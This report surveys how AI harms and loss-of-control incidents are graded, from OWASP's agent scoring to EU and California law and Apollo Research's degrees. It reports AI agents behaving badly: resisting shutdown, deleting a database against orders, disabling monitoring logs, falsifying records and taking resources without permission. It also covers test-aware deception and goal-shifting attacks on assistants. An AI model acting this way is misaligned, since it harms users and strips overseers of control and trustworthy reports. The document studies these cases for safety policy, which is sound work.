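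Suppose assessors estimate that an accident has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and that it would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is then between 0.1 and 10 a year. This estimate is precise enough to distinguish the accident from a billing error, but not to rank it against another accident with the same ranges.

Because the system has no fixed use, the method covers a wide range of possible harms, each in less depth. Its developers prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is sensible for a system with so many uses, but the estimates are only as reliable as the assessors' judgment. Two careful teams could differ by several levels, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which was right. The method prompts assessors to consider deception and record their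 assumptions, but it cannot make test results trustworthy if the system can recognize a test.

### Scoring the weaknesses of AI agents

OWASP has extended CVSS to AI agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, presented version 0.8 of the result in March. Assessors begin with the ordinary CVSS score, $C$, and rate the agent on ten features, including how far it can act without approval, which tools it controls, whether it keeps memories and whether it can modify itself. Each feature counts as 0, 0.5 or 1, and their sum is $F$. The final score is

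$$\text{AIVSS}=\left(C+(10-C)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T\right)\times M$$

$T$ is 1 if attackers are already using the weakness, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. $M$ is 1 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

In one example, an attacker talks to an online assistant over several sessions and gradually changes its goal, so that it gives inaccurate answers without alerting the monitoring. The ordinary score is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and the damage limited. The assistant scores 6.5 on the ten features, and with $T$ at 0.97 and no effective protection its final score is

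$$2.1+7.9\times0.65\times0.97\approx7.1$$

The weakness has moved from low to high severity. In such a case, OWASP concludes that the owner should limit the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before working on the original weakness. Its guidance, which is voluntary, also recommends that a committee classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk before release, with more testing and stricter approval for higher-risk agents.

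The scheme is useful because the same weakness is often more dangerous in an agent that can act on it. But it may not help much in deciding what to fix first. OWASP's ten examples range from low to critical under CVSS, but under the new formula three are high and seven are critical. Strong protections cap the score at 6.7, so even a weakness that could shut off a city's water would then be rated medium. The formula also gives all ten features equal weight, although the ability to act without approval probably matters more for most harms than the ability to remember past conversations. OWASP warns users not to average the scores or treat small differences as meaningful, and describes the value for strong protections as provisional.

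*AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes ranking severity instead of scoring it numerically. Assessors rank groups of people by how severely a system could harm them, then count how often each type of harm affects each group in recorded incidents. A ranking is easier to agree on than a number, but it doesn't show how much worse one harm is than another. Counting past incidents also gives no information about a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

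### What "severe harm" meant at Google DeepMind

An AI company can also make claims about severe harm without defining it. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026). They found no formal definition of severe harm, no thresholds for it, and no classification of harms by type, likelihood or detectability.

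In a separate paper, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It deliberately left the exact threshold open, arguing that society should set it, rather than the company, based on how much risk people collectively accept. It considered the permanent destruction of humanity clearly severe, but not the crash of a self-driving car, because fatal crashes of ordinary cars happen regularly.

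The reviewers replied that society has not agreed on a threshold, but that the company must at least say what scale of harm its argument covers so that outsiders can check it. For their own review, they counted a single incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based these figures on a New York law and British government guidance.

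Barrett and colleagues also applied the three judgments from ISO 26262. Severity was high by DeepMind's description. Exposure could be high if staff used the model across Google, including in work on Search and Android. Controllability was uncertain because the model might get around human oversight. They concluded that the safety case needed much more rigorous engineering than DeepMind had documented.

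DeepMind is right that the threshold should come from outside the company, since carmakers and weapons contractors do not choose their own severity scales either. But DeepMind could have proposed a provisional threshold, as the reviewers did, and left society free to replace it.

DeepMind's car example also mixes severity with frequency. If a harm stops being severe once it happens regularly, AI accidents that killed hundreds of people would count as less severe the more often they occurred. ISO 26262 separates the two, so a fatal crash is S3, the highest class, however common such crashes are.

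## How laws and incident records grade harm

DeepMind left it to society to decide how much harm counts as severe. Lawmakers and international bodies have begun to do this, but their thresholds range from one death to more than 50. Engineers usually grade a failure before it happens, while laws and public records mostly deal with past events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for incident reports, including preventing repeats, noticing new risks, checking whether safeguards work and helping insurers estimate risks.

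### The OECD's five terms

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international body that advises governments, has drafted terms that countries can share. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on more than 30 existing laws, standards and frameworks. An *incident* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. A *hazard* is one that could plausibly lead to an incident. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment.

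The other three terms apply to worse harms:

| How bad the harm is | It has happened | It could plausibly happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the harms above | Incident | Hazard |
| A death; serious harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment; or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious incident | Serious hazard |
| Disruption of a community or society that may test or exceed its capacity to cope | Disaster | Serious hazard |

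The five terms, from hazard to disaster, depend on both how bad the harm is and whether it has happened, so they do not form a single scale of severity. A chatbot whose recipe gives someone mild food poisoning has caused an incident, while a system that could black out a region but has not done so is a serious hazard. Most regulators would want to deal with the serious hazard first.

The terms cover a flaw that has harmed nobody. Near misses count as hazards, and a hazard can lie in a system's design, its training or the setting in which it operates. However, the grade depends on what is "plausible", which the paper does not define. Readers could therefore grade a deceptive agent as anything from a serious hazard to no hazard at all, depending on whether they accept all five premises of the takeover argument.

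Some of the other wording is also hard to apply. A three-day power cut is serious but reversible, so it would count as a serious incident only on other grounds, such as harm to health. Whether an incident is a disaster depends on a community's ability to cope, so the same failure of an emergency phone line could be a disaster for a small town but not for a capital city. "Disaster" is also the highest grade, so it would cover both the small town's phone failure and the permanent loss of human control. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what "serious" means.

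*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) has since made the five terms options on a reporting form with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. Severity and type of harm are mandatory, while the number of people affected, the money lost and how far the system could act without a person are optional. Making these fields optional makes sense if the aim is to get reports from people who know only part of what happened, but a record that contains "serious incident" and no numbers is of little use for ranking. When the framework came out, the OECD's own monitor, which finds incidents in the news, graded severity mostly by physical harm, with levels such as hazard, injury and death, so it had no obvious place for a hiring filter that wrongly rejects 50,000 people.

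### What the law counts as serious

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines the main legal definitions as they stood in April 2026. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is very close to the OECD's wording. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to the most capable general-purpose models and defines "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". One type of critical safety incident involves a model's weights, the numbers set in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model.

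| Legal term | What it takes | Does it cover a flaw that has harmed nobody? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident (EU) | One death or serious harm to a person's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment | Generally no, with a partial exception for fundamental rights |
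| Catastrophic risk (California) | Possible death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Yes, but companies mostly have to report only harm that has happened |
| Critical safety incident: stolen weights (California) | Theft of a model's weights that leads to death, injury or property damage | No |
| Critical safety incident: deception (California) | A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls | Yes |

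The EU also published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to report incidents as part of managing large-scale risks. The code singles out four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control.

California's numerical thresholds are easy to apply but exclude many harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a data breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users, which would fall below both the threshold of 50 serious injuries and that of $1 billion in damage. The EU definition covers more but is harder to apply. Before a company can tell whether its system has infringed fundamental rights, someone has to list the relevant obligations, decide what would infringe each one, and find signs of infringement in data the company holds.

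The EU's rules for computer failures in finance are a possible compromise. They use several moderate thresholds, including more than 100,000 clients or 10% of users affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, and a financial impact of more than €100,000. A bank can check each of these from its own records. Discrimination and manipulation are harder to count, so this approach would probably work better for AI failures that resemble computer failures than for a biased filter.

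The two reports from the start of this discussion could fall under different laws. The hiring filter could be a serious incident in the EU, because discrimination can infringe fundamental rights, but it would not meet California's thresholds. The agent that switched off its operators' log has harmed nobody, so the EU definition would probably not cover it. California's definition might, if the agent was a sufficiently capable model and switching off the log counted as deceiving its developer. A regulator relying on only one of these laws might therefore never receive one of the reports.

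It is unclear whether California's definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in injured nobody and involved little apparent deception of people, but it led OpenAI to pause some of its training.

According to Gomez and colleagues, requiring actual harm makes little sense when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. For example, a company might notice that its model has helped a user design a biological weapon but have no way of learning what the user did next. Public health has a precedent for acting earlier, since countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

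### A five-level scale for recorded harm

The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades a much larger set of cases. It classifies reports from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near misses, and rates their severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in each of ten categories of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker covered 1,600 incidents.

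The categories come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* distinguishes tangible harm from intangible harm, which people cannot directly observe or which has no physical or material effect. Data on tangible harm are more consistent because the harm is easier to detect. The MIT scale reflects this difference, with numbers for deaths and money but mostly adjectives for discrimination. MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, publishes these descriptions for three of the ten categories:

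| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Less than $10,000 | None to noticeable bias |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalized discrimination |
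| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Systemic oppression at global scale |

The scale has no level for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. The column on differential treatment doesn't account for how many people are affected, so a filter that wrongly rejects 500 applicants and one that wrongly rejects five million could get the same level. Careful people could also disagree about whether discrimination is "systemic" or "widespread".

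A language model assigns the grades. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the process. The model first summarizes the reports on an incident and identifies the harms. In a separate step, it rates each harm from this summary without seeing the original commentary, which had contributed to misclassifications. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents might have a rating one or two levels away from a human's, which is a large error on a five-level scale. The tracker's website still reports no systematic validation study, so the ratings are more useful for finding cases than for comparing them closely.

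Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyzed 1,498 incidents from the tracker's June 2026 data. Each incident had separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. For example, a 2018 case involving airline passengers and crew got a 4 for direct physical harm, while one involving warehouse workers got a 2. Direct financial harm was at level 1 in 1,166 incidents and level 5 in only 10. But level 1 includes incidents with no financial harm, and the database depends on voluntary reports, so these counts are a poor guide to how much money AI failures usually cost.

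### What 272 experts expected

The same scale can also describe harms that have not happened. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used it in a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

Each expert considered AI risks within their expertise, from a list of 24, and divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. If a risk could cause several types of harm, they used the highest level that any of them reached. They did this once on the assumption that governments and organizations would add no new protections against AI risks, and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

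| Risk | Average level without new protections | Chance of level 5 without them | Chance of level 5 with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
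| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Without new protections, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With new protections, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, the category closest to goal-level flaws, fell from about 17% to 9%.

These probabilities are very high, partly because of the method. A loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic, although it is only about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. The risks also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons", so experts may have counted the same disaster under each. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures as if the 24 risks were independent, which would imply at least an 89% chance of some catastrophe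 by 2030, since 18 risks have a chance of at least 10% and the other six at least 5%. They describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They also note that earlier forecasting tournaments gave chances of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much worse catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million.

The differences between the top five risks are also too small to show which is worst. For example, the 95% confidence intervals for catastrophe overlap for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competition (12.0% to 21.6%). The study is better evidence that experts consider many AI risks serious than that they agree on how to rank them.

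When the researchers asked all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns without using the scale, the order changed. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth, up from 20th in severity. The experts may have given more weight to risks they had heard more about, or worried about something the scale does not measure.

### Why a 4 in one category is not a 4 in another

The tracker's ratings are meant for comparisons within a category. Mylius does not claim that the same rating means equal severity in different categories, and Saeri and colleagues suspect that some of the top levels differ greatly. For example, a permanent authoritarian world government and one million deaths both count as catastrophic, but such a government might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

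The ratio between the scale's columns for physical harm and money varies widely across levels. At level 3, one casualty corresponds to $1 million and 99 casualties to roughly $100 million, or about $1 million each. At the top of level 4, a million deaths correspond to $10 billion, or only $10,000 each. At the bottom of level 5, the figure is $100,000 each. Nobody chose these values deliberately, but they follow from treating physical and financial harms at the same level as equivalent.

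California's definition of catastrophic risk weighs injuries and property damage in yet another way. An accident that seriously injured 51 people but killed no one would pass the state's threshold, but the MIT scale would put it at level 2, or "minor". Property damage of just over $1 billion would also pass the threshold, but the MIT scale would put it at level 4.

The mismatch matters most when comparing bias-type flaws with other flaws. Going by its description, the health-care software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would probably rate level 2 or 3 for differential treatment, the same as a financial loss of between $10,000 and $100 million. But the software also affected who got medical help, so its grade would depend on which effects had been proved. It might rate higher for physical harm if anyone could show that patients had died because of it.

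### Why the levels cannot be averaged

The numbers from 1 to 5 put harms in order but do not show how far apart they are. Suppose two flaws have each caused three accidents, graded by physical harm. Flaw A caused two accidents at level 1 and one at level 5, and flaw B caused three at level 3. The table compares their averages under the usual numbers and under another set that keeps the levels in the same order:

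| Numbers for the five levels | Average for flaw A | Average for flaw B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.3 | 3 | B |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 4 | 3 | A |

Flaw A killed more than a million people and flaw B caused at most 297 casualties, yet the usual numbers make B look worse. The second set of numbers gives a more sensible answer, but nothing in the scale justifies preferring it. The median, or middle rating, doesn't depend on the choice of numbers, but it would put A at level 1 and B at level 3.

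It is safer to report how many cases reach each level. The Delphi study does this when it gives the chance of level 5, but its average severity scores have the same problem as the example. Dangerous capabilities and competition both average 3.49, even though experts thought dangerous capabilities more likely to cause catastrophe. New protections lowered the average for a typical risk by about 0.44 of a level, but nobody can convert that into lives or dollars.

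Even methods designed to avoid this problem can bring it back. Giudici and colleagues also rank the tracker's harm categories with the measure from *AI Harmonics*, which they describe as avoiding artificial distances between levels. For each rating, they plot the cumulative share of incidents against the rating's position on the scale and take the area under the curve. The tracker's data have six ratings, because they also include 0. If straight lines join the points, $p_r$ is the share of incidents with rating $r$, and $\bar r$ is the average rating, the area is

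$$\sum_{r=0}^{5}p_r\,\frac{r+\tfrac12}{6}=\frac{\bar r+\tfrac12}{6}$$

The measure therefore seems to be another form of the average rating, with the levels equally spaced. The published results fit this formula. It would give 0.25 if every incident had a rating of 1, and environmental harm, which few recorded incidents involve, scores between 0.2499 and 0.2501.

### When other countries should hear about an incident

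Gomez and colleagues avoid an overall score. Their framework for deciding when an incident needs an international response asks a series of questions:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI contribute to the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this type of case, such as military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
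| 4. Pattern | Do recent incidents share a root cause, so that officials should assess them together? |
| 5. Harm | Has harm in a recognized category reached level 4 or 5? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing the incident require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries? |

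The three outcomes are *escalate* (countries need to coordinate), *alert* (they should share information or offer help), and *discard* (no international response is necessary). A leak of a model's weights leads straight to escalation, even if nobody has used them. Severe harm that spreads across borders also leads to escalation. A near miss that reveals a wider problem usually leads to an alert.

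The researchers tried the framework on ten cases. Five led to escalation, including a China-linked spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two led to an alert. In one, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was level 2 or 3, but criminals with the same access could have caused level 4 or 5 harm. In the other alert case, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project.

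Three cases led to no international response (*Discard*) for reasons other than low harm. For example, the framework excluded a case in which AI reportedly selected targets for the Israeli military, because the use was military. *Discard* therefore reflects a decision about who should respond rather than how severe the harm was.

The cases that built up gradually were the hardest. At the peak, users of xAI's Grok were making about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualized images an hour. A single image might be level 2 or 3, but the researchers put the whole pattern at 4 or 5. In another case, OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. There was no single event to report, and no clear start or end.

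When the researchers applied the scale's written descriptions, both cases reached level 3 in several categories, but neither reached level 4 in any. The scale has no way to combine a 3 for privacy with a 3 for harm to rights. The framework still escalated both cases after grouping the incidents, which must have depended partly on the researchers' judgment that the combined harm was severe.

Gomez and colleagues call harms like the one among ChatGPT users *standing conditions*. Escalating such a harm constantly would soon make escalation meaningless, while never escalating it would hide the harm. The researchers suggest borrowing from banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set limit. For instance, if the share of ChatGPT users with these risk factors rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, more than 200,000 additional people would show them each week, which could trigger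 a report. Companies would first have to agree on what to measure and then measure it continuously. Someone other than the companies would also have to approve the limit. Otherwise, the current level of harm could be accepted simply because it was the starting point.

Biased hiring filters are often standing conditions too, because a rejected applicant cannot detect a gap as small as the one Gao and colleagues found. Records of separate events can therefore miss both main kinds of flaw. A biased filter may do harm without any event that people would think to report, and an agent's disabling of its monitoring may go unrecorded if it does no harm.

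AI companies are usually the first to see warning signs but have the least incentive to disclose them, which Gomez and colleagues consider an argument for mandatory reporting. OpenAI's slow response to its early warnings supports their argument. But mandatory reporting would not have revealed Anthropic's three incidents until the company looked for them.

The framework is still a proposal, and ten cases are too few to show how often it would miss something. Its developers tested it themselves, and other assessors might decide differently. They considered 27 possible factors but did not include a system's autonomy as a separate one, because the third criterion already covers loss of control. If an agent with wide permissions and a simple chatbot caused the same harm, the framework would treat them alike unless the agent's developer had already lost control of it.

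## How degrees of loss of control are graded

Gomez and colleagues propose a framework in which countries would coordinate immediately whenever a developer lost control of a model. How often that would happen depends on how loss of control is defined, and official definitions differ.

### Two official definitions

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and other experts, defined it much more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control".

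Stix and colleagues show the difference with a real case in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database, the live data that a piece of software depends on, after its user had explicitly told it not to change anything. This was a loss of control under a literal reading of the EU's words, because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but not under the report's definition, because regaining control was easy. The same is true of Operator, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

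The report's definition has since changed. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, quotes the 2026 edition, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition now includes systems that people could eventually remove at enormous cost, which the older wording left unclear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by AI scientists from several countries, still uses the older wording.

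| Case | EU code, read literally | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database, and its user easily regains control | Yes | No | No |
| An AI locks staff out of hospitals and ports, and removing it is slow and very expensive | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| An AI that nobody can ever remove or redirect | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU meant to include cases like the first, because the code classifies loss of control as a systemic risk. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, and the deletion of one database does not. They add that none of the concrete scenarios they found in the literature describes so little harm. The first reason is convincing as an interpretation of the code, but the second is weaker because people who write scenarios about losing control of AI naturally choose disasters.

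Grading would be clearer if it assessed separately whether people could still direct or stop the system and how much harm the system did. The deleted database would then count as a brief loss of control with limited harm, and graders would not have to broaden or narrow the definition to fit it.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and her colleagues at Apollo Research tried to make these distinctions by grading scenarios on *severity* and *persistence*. Severity combines how many people an event affects and how badly it affects them. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. It has two parts, since people may have to stop both the AI from doing more damage and a process it has already started. For example, if an AI released a virus, switching off the AI would not stop the epidemic.

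They distinguish three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. Stix and colleagues do not consider it a true loss of control.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* causes the greatest possible harm and is permanent. Their main example is human extinction.

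To derive these degrees, the researchers reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for passages that explained in detail how an AI could cause an outcome, and kept those that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others include two pandemics, two infrastructure failures and a war.

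The researchers converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100, where 0 stands for $1 and 100 for $550 trillion:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\log_{10}(\text{dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5\times10^{14})}$$

They put the boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. The US government used a threshold of $1 billion in 2011 to decide which cyberattacks on data were national-level events, and $1.4 billion is that figure after inflation. The logarithm of 1.4 billion is about 9.15, and that of 550 trillion is about 14.74, so the boundary has a score of

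$$100\times\frac{9.15}{14.74}\approx62$$

The same formula gives these scores for some of the scenarios:

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI hacks into financial systems and steals billions | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| An email assistant gradually makes Americans more anxious | $6.32 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| AI systems cause long blackouts in the US and the EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
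| An AI releases a virus that kills 25% to 35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

The cost estimates are rough. For the blackouts, the researchers assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand went unmet for three months, and that each missing megawatt-hour cost $10,000 to $15,000. For the virus, they multiplied 2 to 2.8 billion deaths by $50,000 each. The result depends heavily on that value for a life, because at $1 million per life, two billion deaths would cost $2,000 trillion and the scale would have to be extended upward.

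### Problems with the method

The scores make uncertain estimates look more precise than they are, because a tenfold increase in cost adds only about 7 points anywhere on the scale. For the AI that locks staff out of hospitals and ports, the researchers estimate a cost of $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. The upper figure is about 20 times the lower, but the scores are 82 and 91. How to measure the severity of emerging AI risks is still an open question, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

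The "bounded" category is also too broad for setting priorities. It includes both a $3 billion theft and a virus that kills more than two billion people. A government that prepared equally for everything in the category would prepare far too much for the theft or far too little for the virus.

The 12 scenarios don't show where the lowest degree should end, because all of them are above it. A note in the paper gives the lowest cost as $30 billion. The appendix lists two lower costs, $3 billion and $6.32 billion a year, but both are still above the boundary. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers do not use "loss of control" for smaller events. But the other 28 of the 40 scenarios were too vague for a cost estimate, and some of those may have been smaller.

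The boundary therefore comes entirely from the US government's threshold, and the government had more than one. Its threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million, or roughly $140 million after the same adjustment for inflation. Using this lower threshold would move the boundary from 62 to 55. None of the 12 scenarios would change category, but real cases might. An AI failure that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would be a Deviation at the higher threshold but Bounded at the lower one. The lower threshold seems more suitable for a power grid.

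A more serious problem is that the researchers used the same cost to score both severity and persistence, so both axes of the graph show the same measurement. They justify this by arguing that harms that take longer to interrupt usually cost more, as with blackouts, heat waves and recessions. This is true on average, but some harms that are quick to interrupt cost more than others that last longer.

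Suppose a group of trading agents wipes out $1 trillion in an hour, but the exchange then stops them easily. Another agent hides on thousands of home computers and reappears whenever someone deletes it, but has not yet done any damage. Grading by cost alone gives the trading agents 81 for both severity and persistence, and the hidden agent close to 0 for both. For anyone worried about human control, a persistence score near 0 is badly wrong for an agent that nobody can get rid of.

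*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Bounded loss of control as high severity with low persistence. That summary would describe the trading agents well, but Apollo's data can't support it, because no scenario could score high on one and low on the other.

Time would probably be a better measure of persistence than money. An incident report could state how many hours passed before people stopped the AI and before they stopped the damage it had started. UK AISI, for instance, contained its July incident within about an hour of discovering it. Teams would still have to estimate future harms, but they could at least estimate the same quantity.

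Money is also a poor measure of permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can no longer decide their own future. Two of the four extinction scenarios come from passages about disempowerment, and the researchers priced them as extinction because the passages treated extinction as a likely form of disempowerment. If people lived comfortably under an AI they could never overrule, the economic cost might be small, even though this would be one of the clearest possible cases of losing control. Gruetzemacher notes that extinction will not always follow when regaining control is impossible, so "impossible" in the 2026 definition covers more than Apollo's main example of Strict loss of control.

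Stix and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They describe cost as an imperfect substitute, suggest measures based on health or well-being, and warn that some Deviations could be early signs of something worse. The three degrees are still useful as vocabulary because they let people say that the deleted database and human extinction are different kinds of event without arguing over which one counts as "loss of control".

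### Warning levels based on how far the signs have spread

Apollo's degrees describe how bad an outcome is. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, instead grades how far the warning signs have spread. The idea comes from intelligence agencies, which watch for signs of a coming attack. The report's seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behavior, unauthorized acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralization, and gradual drift in a model's behavior.

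There are five levels above a baseline of 0:

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 Baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 Low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 High | Consistent patterns across several deployments, two or more signs in one system, or signs that are becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
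| 4 Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 Emergency | Failed control mechanisms, ineffective corrections and large-scale harm |

Experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, are an example of Level 1 evidence. They tested whether models would let themselves be shut down in the middle of a task. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority made sabotage less common but did not stop it in every model. If the same behavior appeared once in a company's software, the level would rise to 2, and a consistent pattern across several companies would raise it to 3.

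Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applies today, but they write that all seven indicators have appeared across experiments, academic research and real use. By their own criteria, that implies at least Level 2. Whether it implies Level 3 depends on what counts as a sign. They treat insecure code from AI assistants as a case of goal misgeneralization, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of AI-written code. If ordinary programming mistakes count, there is already a consistent pattern across many deployments, and reaching Level 3 is very weak evidence of loss of control.

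The levels also count findings regardless of how good the evidence is. Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence itself in a review of 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of them independently rated whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence supports it but has serious limitations. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence. The evidence on autonomous replication conflicted, and on balance the studies counted slightly against situational awareness, a model's understanding of what it is and of its situation.

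None of the 19 studies was rated highly for how well its results would apply to real use, and all tested models from mid-2025 or earlier. Some of this weakness may be unavoidable, because researchers can't responsibly test whether a dangerous model could escape by letting it do so. A regulator should therefore not read "weakly plausible" as "unlikely". But several weak studies that find the same sign are also less convincing than the Level 2 label implies.

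In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 by whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at Level 3, but may be starting to lose that ability at Level 4. This is a sensible dividing line, but the written criteria for Level 4 do not mention it.

The break-in at Hugging Face, one of the best-documented incidents so far, can be graded in three ways. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But the agents acquired resources without permission, falsified records and caused measurable harm in the real world, which fits much of Level 4. People were able to stop them and repair the damage, so by Verma's explanation it would be no higher than Level 3. The scale needs clearer rules before anyone attaches legal duties to it.

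### Which scheme suits whom

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write procedures for escalating an incident and practice them regularly.

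Apollo's degrees suit a regulator who is deciding what companies must prepare for. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends different legal duties for each degree, so that governments don't overreact to small failures or underprepare for large ones. For example, a regulator could require a company to record Deviations but to have a tested emergency plan for Bounded loss of control. The regulator would first need to divide the Bounded category and measure persistence separately. The warning levels are more useful for deciding when to watch more closely, because they can rise before anyone is seriously harmed.

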